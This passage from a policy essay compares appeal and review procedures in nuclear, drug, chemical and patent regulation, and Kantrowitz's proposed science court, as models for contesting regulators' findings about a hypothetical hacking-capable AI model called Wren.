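An earlier dispute went to more independent reviewers. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to rules that let plants keep using some cracked steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive water from the rest of the plant. The agency sent his objection to its outside advisory committee on reactor safety. In 2001, about ten years after he raised it, the committee concluded that plants could keep using the rules, but that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research.

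Despite these weaknesses, the process covers technical disagreements, which California's whistleblower law for AI companies handles badly. Peck and Hopenfeld only had to say that their colleagues had reached the wrong technical conclusion, without accusing anyone of breaking the law or lying, and the agency had to reply.

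## Medicines and chemicals: appeals to a second panel of experts

The NRC gives neighbors a hearing when they object to an approval, but regulators of medicines and chemicals reserve their best procedures for companies, usually those objecting to a refusal or an order for more tests.

### Three routes for a company

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises the European Commission on whether to allow a new drug in the EU. If the agency's committee for human medicines gives a negative opinion, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to send its detailed reasons. The committee then has 60 days to decide again. EU law, as quoted in EMA's *Procedural advice on the re-examination of CHMP opinions* (2009), requires the committee to appoint a new lead assessor. The company can argue its case in person and can have the committee consult a group of outside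 specialists. But the committee considers only the points the company raises, and only scientific data that were available the first time. Because the same committee votes again, the process is a reconsideration rather than a merits appeal.

In the US, a company that disputes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision appeals first to the supervisor of whoever made it and then, if necessary, to the next level of management. According to FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution*, the agency answers within 30 days for most drug applications. The appeal relies on evidence the original reviewers already had, so a company with new data has to go back to them. A senior official normally decides, though the company can ask for a meeting of outside advisers.

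The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has a more independent body, a three-member Board of Appeal that includes a lawyer and a technical expert. Its chairman, Antoine Buchet, called it "100% in the Agency, and 100% independent" in ECHA's *Annual report from the Chair of the Board of Appeal* (2020). The board can replace ECHA's decision with its own or send the case back, so this is a merits appeal.

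An appeal to the board also suspends ECHA's decision. The board mostly hears disputes about orders to supply safety data on a chemical or to share data with other companies, not bans. While the appeal is pending, the company can usually keep selling the chemical and doesn't have to start the required tests. If AI law copied this rule, Alder could keep selling Wren while it disputed an order to test the filter again. Suspension makes some sense for chemicals, because many of the tests use animals and nobody can undo an unnecessary one, but it also delays evidence that might show the chemical is dangerous.

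### Lecanemab: an error or a smaller claim?

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, clears a protein called amyloid beta from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. EMA (2024) describes the main study, which gave 1,795 people either lecanemab or a placebo. After 18 months, symptoms had worsened only slightly less in patients on lecanemab than in those on the placebo, as measured on a scale from 0 to 18. Some patients on lecanemab also developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, which usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally serious. The risk was highest in people with two copies of a gene variant called ApoE4.

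In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing the drug because the benefit was too small to outweigh this risk. The company, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed leaving out patients with two copies of ApoE4. It reanalyzed the same study without the 274 participants in that group.

| | All participants | One or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Average worsening on lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
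| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.53 points |
| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

On November 14, the committee recommended approval for the narrower group, 112 days after the refusal. It added conditions, including regular brain scans and a controlled access program. The Commission approved the drug in April 2025.

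Eisai seems to have won mainly by seeking approval for fewer patients. Narrowing the group hardly changed the benefit, but the rate of brain swelling fell by more than a quarter. Judging from these figures, roughly a third of the excluded patients who took lecanemab had this swelling. Regulators are usually wary when a company picks a subgroup after seeing the results, because some group in almost any trial will look better by chance. This subgroup was more credible because doctors already had good reason to think that ApoE4 raised the risk of swelling.

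But the smaller claim may not fully explain the change in decision. In July the committee thought a benefit of 0.45 points was too small, and in November it accepted 0.53 points, although brain swelling was still about seven times as common in the narrower group as on placebo. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that benefit justifies the risk, and the new assessors may have weighed the two differently.

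The case of a similar drug, Eli Lilly's Kisunla, makes this more plausible. The committee refused it in March 2025 even though Lilly had already proposed limiting it to people with no copy of ApoE4, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly to appeal after CHMP rejects Alzheimer's drug Kisunla*. The committee reversed itself in July, as Brizmohun (2025) reports in *Lilly Wins EU Thumbs Up For Kisunla After EMA Reverses Rejection*, and the eventual approval also covered people with one copy, a wider group than the one rejected in March. A plan to increase the dose more slowly may have helped, and the committee may have wanted to treat two similar drugs alike.

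I would not call either refusal a clear scientific error, since nobody showed that the committee had misread the data.

In March 2024, EMA discarded its neurology group's advice on Eisai's lecanemab because of the agency's conflict-of-interest policy, according to Pink Sheet's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. Earlier that month, the EU's Court of Justice had annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence, because an expert at the re-examination was also working on a rival product. The drug's maker didn't have to prove that the expert was biased. Alder could cite that ruling if the Commission kept an evaluator with a conflict of interest because Alder hadn't "unequivocally" proved the problem.

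### How often companies win

EMA's yearly totals are a poor guide to how often re-examination succeeds, because they can leave out refusals that the committee later reversed. For example, EMA's *CHMP statistics* (2018) cut that year's count of negative opinions from six to five after the committee changed its mind about the cancer drug Nerlynx.

Other counts vary widely. Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* reported that all five re-examinations of new drug applications completed in 2017 failed. *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* (2026) found that, of 60 cancer drug applications between January 2020 and January 2025, three received negative opinions, and the committee reversed two of them.

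*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers new drugs that failed to win approval between 2021 and 2025. Of the 16 companies that received a refusal, 12 asked for re-examination. Five of those withdrew before it finished and seven were refused again. The study could not have found any successes because it left out drugs that eventually won approval. At least three other requests succeeded, for lecanemab, Kisunla and Rezurock (which received its positive opinion in January 2026, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*). Including them gives at least three successes in 15 requests, or 20%, and any other reversals would raise that figure.

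The FDA's numbers look similar at first. The agency granted 23 of the 140 appeals that its drug center accepted and reviewed between 2003 and 2014, or 16%. The rate was lower toward the end of that period. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, counted five appeals granted and 55 denied in fiscal years 2011 to 2014.

Torrente and Kaur (2018) argue in *Formal Dispute Resolution* that these figures understate how useful appeals are. The FDA counts each level of appeal separately, so a company that loses twice over one drug adds two denials to the count. A denial can also give the company much of what it wanted. In one of their cases, a senior office rejected both the company's method for handling missing data and the reviewers' method, and suggested a third. The drug passed under that method and won approval without a new study, but the FDA's count would show two denials.

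Torrente and Kaur worked on nine products that went through the process from 2015 to 2018. They think the FDA would count three appeals granted and nine denied, whereas they count seven wins and two losses, a success rate of 78%. That rate is probably much too high for companies in general, because they are lawyers who handle such appeals and advise clients against filing weak ones. Still, they seem right that a denial can be valuable, for example when an agency upholds its finding on Wren but tells Alder exactly which test would change its mind.

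At ECHA, appellants won 24.5% of cases, the Board of Appeal dismissed another 24.5%, and appellants withdrew 51%, according to ECHA figures from around 2018, when the board had made more than a hundred decisions. Most of the withdrawals followed a correction by the executive director or a settlement, so companies probably got at least part of what they wanted in more than half of all cases. ECHA's *Report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* gives similar proportions for 2013 and 2014. Of 15 final decisions in those years, four favored the appellant, four went against it and seven followed a withdrawal.

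A company that loses an appeal to the board usually has to pay for some tests, while a company that loses at EMA can't sell its drug. ECHA can also drop one test without approving anything, which makes settlement easier. Because of these differences, the rates don't show that an independent board is two or three times as good at finding errors. Companies also choose whether to appeal, so none of these rates measures how often the regulators' decisions are wrong.

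### How closely the Board of Appeal examines the science

On September 20, 2019, the EU's General Court decided two cases that settled the limits of the board's powers. The companies and governments involved wanted opposite things from the board.

*BASF Grenzach v ECHA* concerned triclosan, an antibacterial in consumer products. ECHA had asked for more information about triclosan's risks, and the board had rejected BASF's appeal. BASF argued that the board should have evaluated triclosan again from the beginning, not just considered the arguments and evidence in the appeal.

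*Germany v ECHA* concerned BENPAT, a rubber additive. The board had canceled part of a request for more information about it. Germany argued that member states decide what information to request, so the board should not have examined the science at all.

The court rejected both arguments. The board can examine the scientific content of a decision in detail, but it doesn't start again. Because its members have the necessary expertise, it can look for more than manifest errors, unlike the EU courts, which are generally limited to those on complex technical questions. The company has to identify a mistake and support its claim with detailed arguments and evidence. If the board finds a mistake, it can substitute a different decision, but it must first consider whether sending the case back would be better.

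The court also said that to demand more information about a chemical, ECHA must show a potential risk that needs clarifying and a realistic possibility that the new information will lead to better ways of managing that risk. ECHA doesn't have to prove that the chemical is harmful before ordering a test, because requiring that proof would defeat the purpose of testing.

Suppose a similar board heard Alder's appeal. If Alder argued that four of Wren's break-ins never happened, the board could check the records and change the finding. It could also decide whether practice networks were good evidence about real ones. It wouldn't look for other mistakes or run 40 new tests just because Alder asked for a second opinion. This seems a good compromise, since it gives a technical dispute a proper hearing without repeating the agency's work. But the challenger has to find the mistake, which would be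 much easier for Alder than for the hospital.

The process can also be slow. In a dispute over whether to gather more information, BASF appealed in 2014, the board ruled in December 2016, and the court gave its judgment almost three years later.

### Asking the FDA for a stricter decision

Nobody can ask EMA to re-examine an opinion because it was too favorable. EMA's *Re-examination* defines the procedure as a review "triggered at the request of the applicant". Patients, carers and doctors sent the committee their views on lecanemab, but only after Eisai had started the process. The Commission asked the committee to consider new safety information that appeared after the November opinion. In February 2025 the committee decided that its opinion didn't need to change, and doctors who disagreed had no right to demand another review.

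The FDA is more open, at least formally. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking it to take an action, such as withdrawing a drug. The agency must respond within 180 days, but it can respond by saying it needs more time.

Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing AI developers, petitioned the FDA in 2006 to withdraw propoxyphene, a painkiller sold as Darvon. It argued that the drug could disturb the heart's rhythm and did little for pain. In 2009 the FDA refused to withdraw the drug but strengthened its warnings and required a new study of its effects on the heart. The study found dangerous changes in the heart even at normal doses, and the manufacturer stopped selling the drug in November 2010 at the FDA's request. Although the petition formally failed, it helped produce the evidence that settled the dispute, but patients kept taking propoxyphene for more than four years after it was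 filed.

The best-known statistics come from the legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, who found that the FDA denied 92% of a group of petitions between 2011 and 2015 that could have delayed cheaper generic drugs. Brand-name companies, which profit from delay, filed most of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how the FDA treats a health group with a serious safety concern.

### Doctors without standing and retailers with it

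The FDA approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 2000. Groups of doctors who oppose abortion petitioned against the approval in 2002, and the agency did not reject the petition until 2016. It also relaxed the conditions for using the drug that year and again in 2021. Several doctors and medical associations sued in 2022, arguing that the FDA had underestimated the risks.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a group of doctors lacked standing to challenge the FDA's looser rules on mifepristone. The doctors didn't prescribe the drug, but they said the looser rules would cause more complications, so they might have to treat these patients against their consciences or spend less time on others. The Court replied that federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and that the other injuries were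 too speculative. It added that if doctors could sue because a policy might send more patients to the hospital, they could challenge rules on almost anything, including guns and car safety.

The associations also said they had spent time and money opposing the FDA's decisions. The Court held that a group can't create standing in this way. This is much stricter than the California rule that the nonprofits suing AI developers are relying on. The Court also accepted that perhaps nobody would have standing to challenge the FDA's decisions. People with objections could still take them to the agency, the president or Congress.

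The hospital worried about Wren would have similar trouble under the federal injury rule, even though it fears being attacked itself as well as having to treat the victims.

A year later the Court was much more open to a challenge from shops that wanted to sell a refused product. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the FDA had refused to authorize some of the company's flavored e-cigarettes. The company is based in North Carolina, but it wanted to sue in the Fifth Circuit, which had been friendlier to the industry. A Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association joined it there. The FDA objected that only the applicant could challenge the refusal.

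The Court ruled 7-2 against the FDA. The law lets "any person adversely affected" challenge a refusal, and a retailer loses sales when it can't stock a product. The Court didn't decide whether the refusal was justified. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, argued in dissent that Congress hadn't meant to protect retailers' interests at this stage.

The two cases involved different laws, so the Court wasn't being inconsistent. But the tobacco law favors people who want a product on the market. It provides a special route to court for challenging a refusal to authorize a product, but doesn't mention challenges to an approval. A health group that objected to an approval would have to sue under the general law on agency decisions and prove an injury of its own. A similar law on AI would let a company that resells Wren challenge a restriction because of lost sales, while the hospital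 might not be able to challenge a clearance.

### Environmental groups in the EU

The EU gives environmental groups something closer to a right of reply. Under the Aarhus Regulation of 2006, a qualifying group can ask an EU institution to review its own decision. The group has eight weeks to file and must present substantial evidence that raises serious doubts about the decision, but it doesn't have to prove that a chemical is unsafe or that the decision harmed the group itself. The institution must normally answer within 16 weeks, and if it refuses the request, the group can ask the EU courts to review that answer. Since 2023, members of the public have also been able to request a review in some circumstances, for example with support from at least 4,000 people in several countries.

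These requests have a poor record of success. Groups made roughly 40 in the first dozen years or so. The institutions rejected many without considering the substance, often because the rules then covered only decisions about a particular company or product. They considered the rest but apparently didn't reverse any decisions. Lawmakers widened the rules in 2021, which has made requests easier to file, but there is little sign that the institutions have become much more willing to admit a mistake.

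Groups have had some success in court. In February 2025 the General Court ruled for three of them in cases about pesticides, including the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission had kept extending old approvals because it hadn't finished its safety reviews on time. The court held that the Commission couldn't do this routinely without checking whether the manufacturer was responsible for the delay. By then the Commission had already renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

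This is still a better position than the hospital would have under the AI Act, because the institution must give a reasoned reply that a court can check.

### Why regulators give refused companies more rights

One reason is that a refusal causes a direct loss to an identifiable company, which has usually spent years and a lot of money on its product. EU law describes re-examination as a better guarantee of applicants' rights. An approval rarely causes anyone such a direct loss, even if it puts many people at some risk.

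Drug regulators can also argue that the original decision protects the public, because a company has to show that its drug works and is safe enough before selling it. A doubtful drug should therefore fail even if nobody files an objection. This argument is much weaker for AI models, which developers in the US and the EU can generally release without permission.

Companies could also use challenges to block their rivals. If anybody could suspend an approval by challenging it, brand-name drug companies would have an easy way to keep generics off the market. Congress dealt with this in 2007 by barring the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The risk of such misuse is a good reason not to let challenges suspend approvals automatically, but it doesn't justify leaving a serious objection unanswered for 14 years, as the FDA did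 with mifepristone.

The best reason may be that regulators keep learning about a drug once people use it, whereas a drug they refuse produces much less new evidence. In 2025, EMA received over 1.7 million reports of suspected side effects and reviewed 1,201 possible warning signs. Its safety committee assessed 60 of these in detail, and 26 led to changes in the information for doctors and patients. A wrong approval may therefore come to light without a formal appeal.

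This works best when a doctor can see that a patient got sick after taking a particular drug. A hospital is much less likely to trace an attack back to Wren.

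## Patents: a technical finding that almost anyone may challenge

Medicines regulators mostly hear appeals from companies whose products they have refused. Patent offices are much more open to people who object to an approval, because almost anyone can ask them to cancel a patent they have granted.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. An examiner must first find that the invention is new and wouldn't have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. The examiner makes this technical finding by corresponding with the applicant, who wants the patent and often knows the subject better. Competitors take no part, although they can usually read the file later. An agency that clears an AI model after talking only to its developer would have much the same problem, because the developer wants approval and often knows the model better than the agency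 does.

The comparison has limits. A wrong patent rarely endangers anyone. It mostly hurts competitors, who know about it and can afford to challenge it. A hospital, however, may never learn that Wren, Alder's hacking model, was used against it. A patent challenger can also win with public evidence, such as an old article describing the same invention, but Alder holds most of the evidence about Wren.

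### Opposition in Europe

For nine months after the European Patent Office (EPO) grants a patent, anyone except the owner can oppose it, without showing any injury. An opponent can argue that the invention isn't new or is obvious, that the patent doesn't explain it properly, or that the patent goes beyond the original application. The office doesn't weigh the strength of the evidence before admitting an opposition, according to the law firm Finnegan, so its admission test is less strict than the NRC's test for contentions.

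Challengers can also hide their identity by filing through someone else. GreyB's *EPO Patent Opposition Trend (2021-2026)* lists Strawman Limited as the most active opponent. Allowing this for AI safety findings would help a software firm that depends on Alder and is afraid to complain openly, but it would also help a rival hide its involvement.

Three examiners decide the case, usually after a hearing. They can revoke the patent, uphold it or let the owner keep a narrower version. They can also continue after the opponent withdraws, so paying the opponent to withdraw doesn't always save a bad patent. *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate* (Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg, 2019) reports that more than 85% of oppositions end in a decision.

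A standard case takes 19.1 months on average, according to the EPO. The losing side can appeal to the Boards of Appeal, which are independent of the examiners, and about 42% of decisions are appealed. The patent stays in force during the case and, even if revoked, until any appeal ends.

Some opponents have no product to sell. In 2001 the EPO granted Myriad Genetics a patent on testing for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Institut Curie, a French cancer center, and several others opposed it. They showed that Myriad's early applications contained errors in the gene's sequence, and that the correct sequence was public before Myriad filed it. The panel revoked the patent in 2004, but a board of appeal restored a much narrower version in 2008.

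### Inter partes review in the United States

In 2011, Congress created inter partes review, which lets a challenger petition the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) to cancel a patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. The challenger can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications. The petition must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim, but the office's director can refuse even a petition that meets this test.

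If the office accepts the petition, three administrative judges from its Patent Trial and Appeal Board hold something like a small trial, with expert testimony, limited questioning of witnesses and a hearing. They normally have a year to decide. The challenger must show that the claim is more likely than not invalid. A court would require "clear and convincing" evidence, a much heavier burden, so a company facing a patent lawsuit has good reason to try the office first.

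In return, a challenger that loses in a final decision can't use in court any argument that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the review. A similar rule for AI could give Alder a quick expert review of Wren's score but stop it from repeating the same argument before a judge.

### What the success rates mean

Opponents challenged 2.1% of the patents that the European Patent Office granted in 2025. The rate was 8.5% in agriculture and food and 0.5% in digital technology. In 2023 the office revoked 38% of opposed patents, narrowed about 32% and upheld 30%, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office*.

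Opposition costs money, so companies choose patents that get in their way and that they think they can beat. Mewburn Ellis' *Most opposed patents of 2025* puts patents for the best-selling drugs Entresto and Jardiance at the top of its list. Because of this selection, these results don't show that 70% of all European patents are flawed. Many patents are also worth too little for anyone to check, so the low opposition rate doesn't show that the other 98% are sound.

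Measuring the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody has complained about. The EPO's internal quality audit found a wrong assessment of novelty or inventiveness in 6.6% of cases in 2025. Opposition changes only about 1.5% of patents, so if the audit's rate held for all patents, opposition could correct at most about a quarter of these errors. The true error rate may be higher, because an auditor probably searches less hard than a rival with millions at stake.

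Few patents are opposed, but challenges to AI clearances may be more common. There are relatively few frontier models and each is worth a great deal, so they are more like the patents on best-selling drugs. To learn how often it wrongly cleared models, an agency would have to retest some that nobody had challenged.

### When the original examiner sits on the panel

The examiner who granted a European patent can sit on the panel that hears the opposition, but can't chair it, and the other two members must be new to the case. Gaessler and colleagues saw that this creates a natural experiment, in which circumstances divide cases into groups almost at random.

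EPO officials interviewed for the study said that the original examiner sat mainly when nobody else with the right expertise was free. The owner and the opponent have no say in the choice. The examiner's presence was also not significantly related to common measures of the patent's value or to the characteristics of the two sides. So if patents do better when the original examiner sits, the examiner is probably the reason.

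Nagler and Sorg (2019), in *The disciplinary effect of post-grant review*, examined 29,009 oppositions filed between 1994 and 2010. The original examiner sat on 68% of the panels, and the panels revoked or narrowed 70.5% of the patents. In a simple comparison, panels that included the original examiner were 7.1 percentage points less likely to revoke or narrow a patent. The difference was 4.3 points after adjusting for the years of the application and the decision. The smaller estimate is probably better, because original examiners sat less often in later years, when results may have changed for other reasons. It implies that panels revoked or narrowed about 69% of patents with the original examiner present, compared with 73% without.

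That is a modest effect, but the original examiner has only one vote in three. Suppose the other two members disagree in a fifth of cases, and the examiner affects the result only by voting. The examiner then matters only in that fifth, and would have to side with the owner about 22 points more often than a newcomer would in those cases to move the overall rate by 4.3 points. An official reviewing their own decision alone could therefore have a much larger effect.

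The studies don't show which panels were right, and the original examiner may understand the patent better. The Boards of Appeal overturn decisions in the owner's favor more often than decisions against the owner, which could mean that panels are too lenient. But Gaessler and colleagues note that owners have a harder task on appeal, because they have to argue against damaging evidence that someone has already found.

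Nagler and Sorg also found that inventors who lost in these borderline cases filed about 20% fewer patent applications over the next decade. The drop was mostly in applications that seemed weak when examiners compared them with earlier work. Supporters of nuclear hearings say that the threat of a challenge makes applicants more careful. Nagler and Sorg's finding is decent evidence that losing a challenge has that effect, at least for patents.

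In *Dear Mr. President A word on the composition of the Opposition Division*, Köllner (2024) urged the EPO's president to keep original examiners off these panels. The office now says it uses an entirely new panel "wherever possible" but still keeps one original examiner in fields where expertise is limited.

CAISI is small enough to have the same shortage. If Alder disputed Wren's 23 break-ins, the people best able to check the count might be those who made it. The patent evidence suggests that they should explain their work to the reviewers but vote only if no one else competent is available. EMA partly does this by appointing a new lead assessor for a re-examination. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would decide the outcome of hearings on the secretary's own orders. The secretary would presumably be inclined to defend a finding of danger, just as examiners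 seem inclined to defend the patents they granted.

### The US office limits which challenges it hears

The US argument over self-review was about whether the judges who accept a challenge should also decide the case. For years, the same three judges normally did both. In *Ethicon Endo-Surgery v. Covidien* (2016), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, allowed this. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, and Marlott quotes her concern that the judges would be "defending their prior decisions to institute the trial". That would be a bias against the patent owner, the opposite of the one in Europe.

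In 2025 the USPTO began refusing many more petitions for reasons unrelated to whether the patent was valid. One reason was the owner's "settled expectations", which generally protected patents more than six years old, with exceptions for problems such as an examiner's error, according to Wilson Sonsini's *January 2026 PTAB Review* (2026). In October the new director, John Squires, took over deciding which petitions to accept and began announcing routine decisions in summary notices. In March 2026 he added US manufacturing and small businesses to the factors considered. The share of petitions accepted fell from 68% in fiscal 2024 to 42% in the first part of fiscal 2026, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*.

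A rule proposed in October 2025 would go further by blocking a review if another forum had already upheld the claims or if a court was likely to rule on them first, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. The rule still wasn't final a year later, when the Innovation Alliance was urging the administration to adopt it (McDermott 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*).

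The case for limiting challenges is mostly that patent owners face repeated attacks. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the proposed rule, cites official figures showing that in more than 80% of reviews, the challenger is also disputing the patent in a lawsuit. It adds that 54% of petitions target a patent that faces other petitions too. The ban on repeating arguments covers only the losing challenger and parties closely connected to it, so another company can file a new challenge and the owner has to pay for another defense. C4IP argues that this hurts small companies most, because a patent may be the main thing they have to sell.

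Alder could face this problem too if each of its rivals could separately challenge Wren's clearance. But an office can reduce repetition without turning away good challenges. The EPO hears all the oppositions to a patent together, and its nine-month limit stops new ones from being filed years later.

Critics of the US changes worry about access and secrecy. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Proposes New Institution Rules and Director Takes Over Merits-Based Institution Decisions* (2025) warned that summary decisions could make the process less transparent and less predictable. Foley & Lardner's *USPTO Director Takes Control of IPR and PGR Institution Decisions* asked whether a notice would show if a petition had failed on the merits.

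The restrictions also fit poorly with the purpose of correcting errors. If an invention wasn't new when it was patented, the patent is still a mistake years later, and a company may not know about it until the patent's owner sues. The proposed rule would protect some patents only because an earlier challenger couldn't meet the heavier burden of proof in court. Protecting older findings would be especially bad for AI, because people keep discovering new ways around a model's safeguards after its release.

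Squires has since reversed part of this. In Squires and Duffy (2026), *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, he told the judges that from November 16 they would again decide whether a petition's arguments are strong enough, and a new panel would then hold the trial. This answers Newman's concern, although the memo says that any perception of self-interest has no basis in fact. Squires kept the power to refuse petitions for other reasons. The office refused about 60% of petitions for such reasons in June 2025 but only 15% in September 2026. He credits challengers with adapting to his policies, but Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports a steep fall in filings at the end of 2025, so some challengers had probably given up.

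The right to challenge a patent has changed a great deal without Congress passing a new law. By statute, a challenger can't appeal the patent office's refusal to hear its petition. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit held that the office's earlier instructions on refusing petitions during a lawsuit were general policy, so the office could issue them without inviting public comment (National Law Review's *USPTO Director IPR Institution Discretion Survives APA Challenge* (2026)). An AI agency with similar discretion could open or close its appeal process as its leadership changed.

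### A public-interest challenger without an appeal

In 2006 Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, asked the USPTO to reexamine a patent on human embryonic stem cell cultures. The group said that the patent's owner, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, burdened taxpayer-funded research in California by enforcing the patent. Inter partes review later replaced the procedure the group used, which was also open to any third party. The group took part in the case, but the office upheld the patent's amended claims.

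In *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), the Federal Circuit dismissed Consumer Watchdog's appeal without considering whether the patent was valid, even though the statute said the group could appeal. Consumer Watchdog did no stem cell work and had no plans to, so it didn't have an injury of its own, which federal courts require. The court reasoned that Congress had given the group a right to request a reexamination and take part in it, which it had received, but not a right to win. Congress could relax some of the requirements for an appeal, but not the need for an injury. The court later applied this rule to inter partes review in *Phigenix v. ImmunoGen* (2017).

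A patent owner that loses can always appeal, because losing its patent is an injury. A nonprofit challenger like Consumer Watchdog may be unable to appeal because it has no such injury, which gives the US patent office a reason to favor the owner. In Europe, a losing opponent can go to the Boards of Appeal without showing an injury, because the boards are part of the patent office.

If Congress let the hospital demand a second look at Wren's clearance, it would probably also need to create an independent board of this kind to hear the hospital's appeal, because a federal court would likely refuse to hear it.

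## The science court and the evidence on adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

An independent board can find facts by hearing opposing sides, as in a contested reactor hearing, or by investigating for itself, as the European Commission does when it evaluates a model. In the 1970s a group of American scientists wanted to settle disputed science by hearing opposing sides in a "science court". The White House supported the idea, but the court never heard a full case. Economists and psychologists have compared the two methods in theory and in experiments.

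### A court for scientific facts

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a science court in 1967. He thought the government's scientific advisory committees often included people with preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public. Jurs (2010) writes in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from its political and moral parts, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the results. Kantrowitz added cross-examination to the proposal in 1975.

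A task force under President Gerald Ford, with Kantrowitz as chair, published a detailed design for a science court in 1976. Each side would have scientific advocates, whom the court would choose roughly as the government chooses contractors. A referee would collect the factual claims and find out which ones both sides accepted. The advocates would argue about the rest in public and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields. These judges would publish the agreed claims, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of those nobody could yet settle, but they wouldn't recommend a policy.

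Some critics doubted that neutral judges existed, since anyone able to follow the dispute would probably already have a view. Others feared that an official verdict would silence dissent, although *Proposed Science Court* explains that a ruling would hold only until new evidence appeared. About 250 people discussed the plan at a conference in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed a trial run. Jimmy Carter became president that month, and his administration had other priorities.

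### The Minnesota power line

Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line from North Dakota across Minnesota farmland, and many farmers wanted to stop it. The state's supreme court ruled unanimously for the cooperatives in September 1977, but farmers kept protesting. Governor Rudy Perpich tried to get both sides to accept a science court to examine the line's effects on health and safety.

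*Chronology of Power Line Controversy* (Helland, 1978), a timeline for state legislators, shows how close Governor Perpich came to convening a science court. On November 19, representatives of the power line's opponents agreed to take part without insisting on a halt to construction. The cooperatives refused on November 30. On December 19, Perpich announced that the cooperatives had changed their minds, but the next day a meeting of opponents decided not to take part unless construction stopped. The governor's office held a meeting on January 17 to start choosing the people who would run each side's case, but the opponents didn't come. State troopers arrested 14 protesters the same day.

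The farmers had good reason to care about construction, because a finding that the line was unsafe would help them less once the line was running. The cooperatives promised to lower the voltage or even dismantle the line if a hazard was found, but the farmers would have had to trust them to do it.

The opponents also wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the power at all. The magazine Rain reported in 1978 that more than 6,500 people had gathered to demand this. The farmers had objected to the project itself from the start. Paul Wellstone, who supported them and later became a US senator, said in a WFMT radio interview that at first they "didn't talk so much about health and safety".

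The science court failed before anyone argued about health, because the sides couldn't agree on what effect it would have in the interim or which questions it would answer. Kantrowitz replied that the threat alone of a science court had worked elsewhere. He said it had got doctors to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies then changed their advice.

### Can anyone separate facts from values?

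The most common objection was that a court can't isolate the facts in a political dispute. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who served on the task force, tested this on a similar argument over power lines in New York. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) reports the test, in which Mazur refereed between Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, the main scientific critics of the lines, and four experts who thought the lines were safe.

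Marino and Becker first claimed that the lines' electric and magnetic fields "can cause biological effects", that such effects were likely, and that nobody could show them to be harmless. The other experts objected that these claims were untestable. To refute the first, they would have had to rule out every possible effect on the body.

Mazur passed the criticism back, and Marino and Becker rewrote their list to claim that people exposed to a particular kind of line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nerve function, and behavior. A study could test that, though one expert still wanted the exact measurements fixed in advance. The two sides had been fighting since 1974 with almost no direct contact, and the exchange also settled one point completely when an expert denied holding a view that Marino and Becker had attributed to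 him.

The same exercise would help with Wren, Alder's hacking model. The claim "Wren could help criminals" is as hard to refute as the first list. Both sides could test the claim "Wren lets a person with a year's training break into networks they can't enter with existing tools."

In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) drew on this and several small trials at universities. He reported that separating factual questions from policy was never a serious problem, and that opponents disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought. The remaining disagreements were always about questions the existing data couldn't answer. Because judges could only report that the answers were unknown, he concluded that a science court didn't need them, and that a referee and a clear list of agreed and disputed facts would be enough.

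He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. In New York, the experts who thought the lines were safe criticized the lists but refused to debate. One worried that a hearing would give Marino's arguments credit they didn't deserve. A voluntary procedure for AI will probably have the same problem, because a developer whose model is already on sale has little to gain from a hearing.

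Mazur showed that people can write factual questions without policy in them. Deciding how much evidence is enough is much harder. In an example from his own work, a study finds more cancers among people exposed to radiation, but the result narrowly misses the usual statistical cutoff. Whether a panel sticks to the cutoff and reports no proven effect depends on whether it considers a false alarm or a missed danger the worse mistake.

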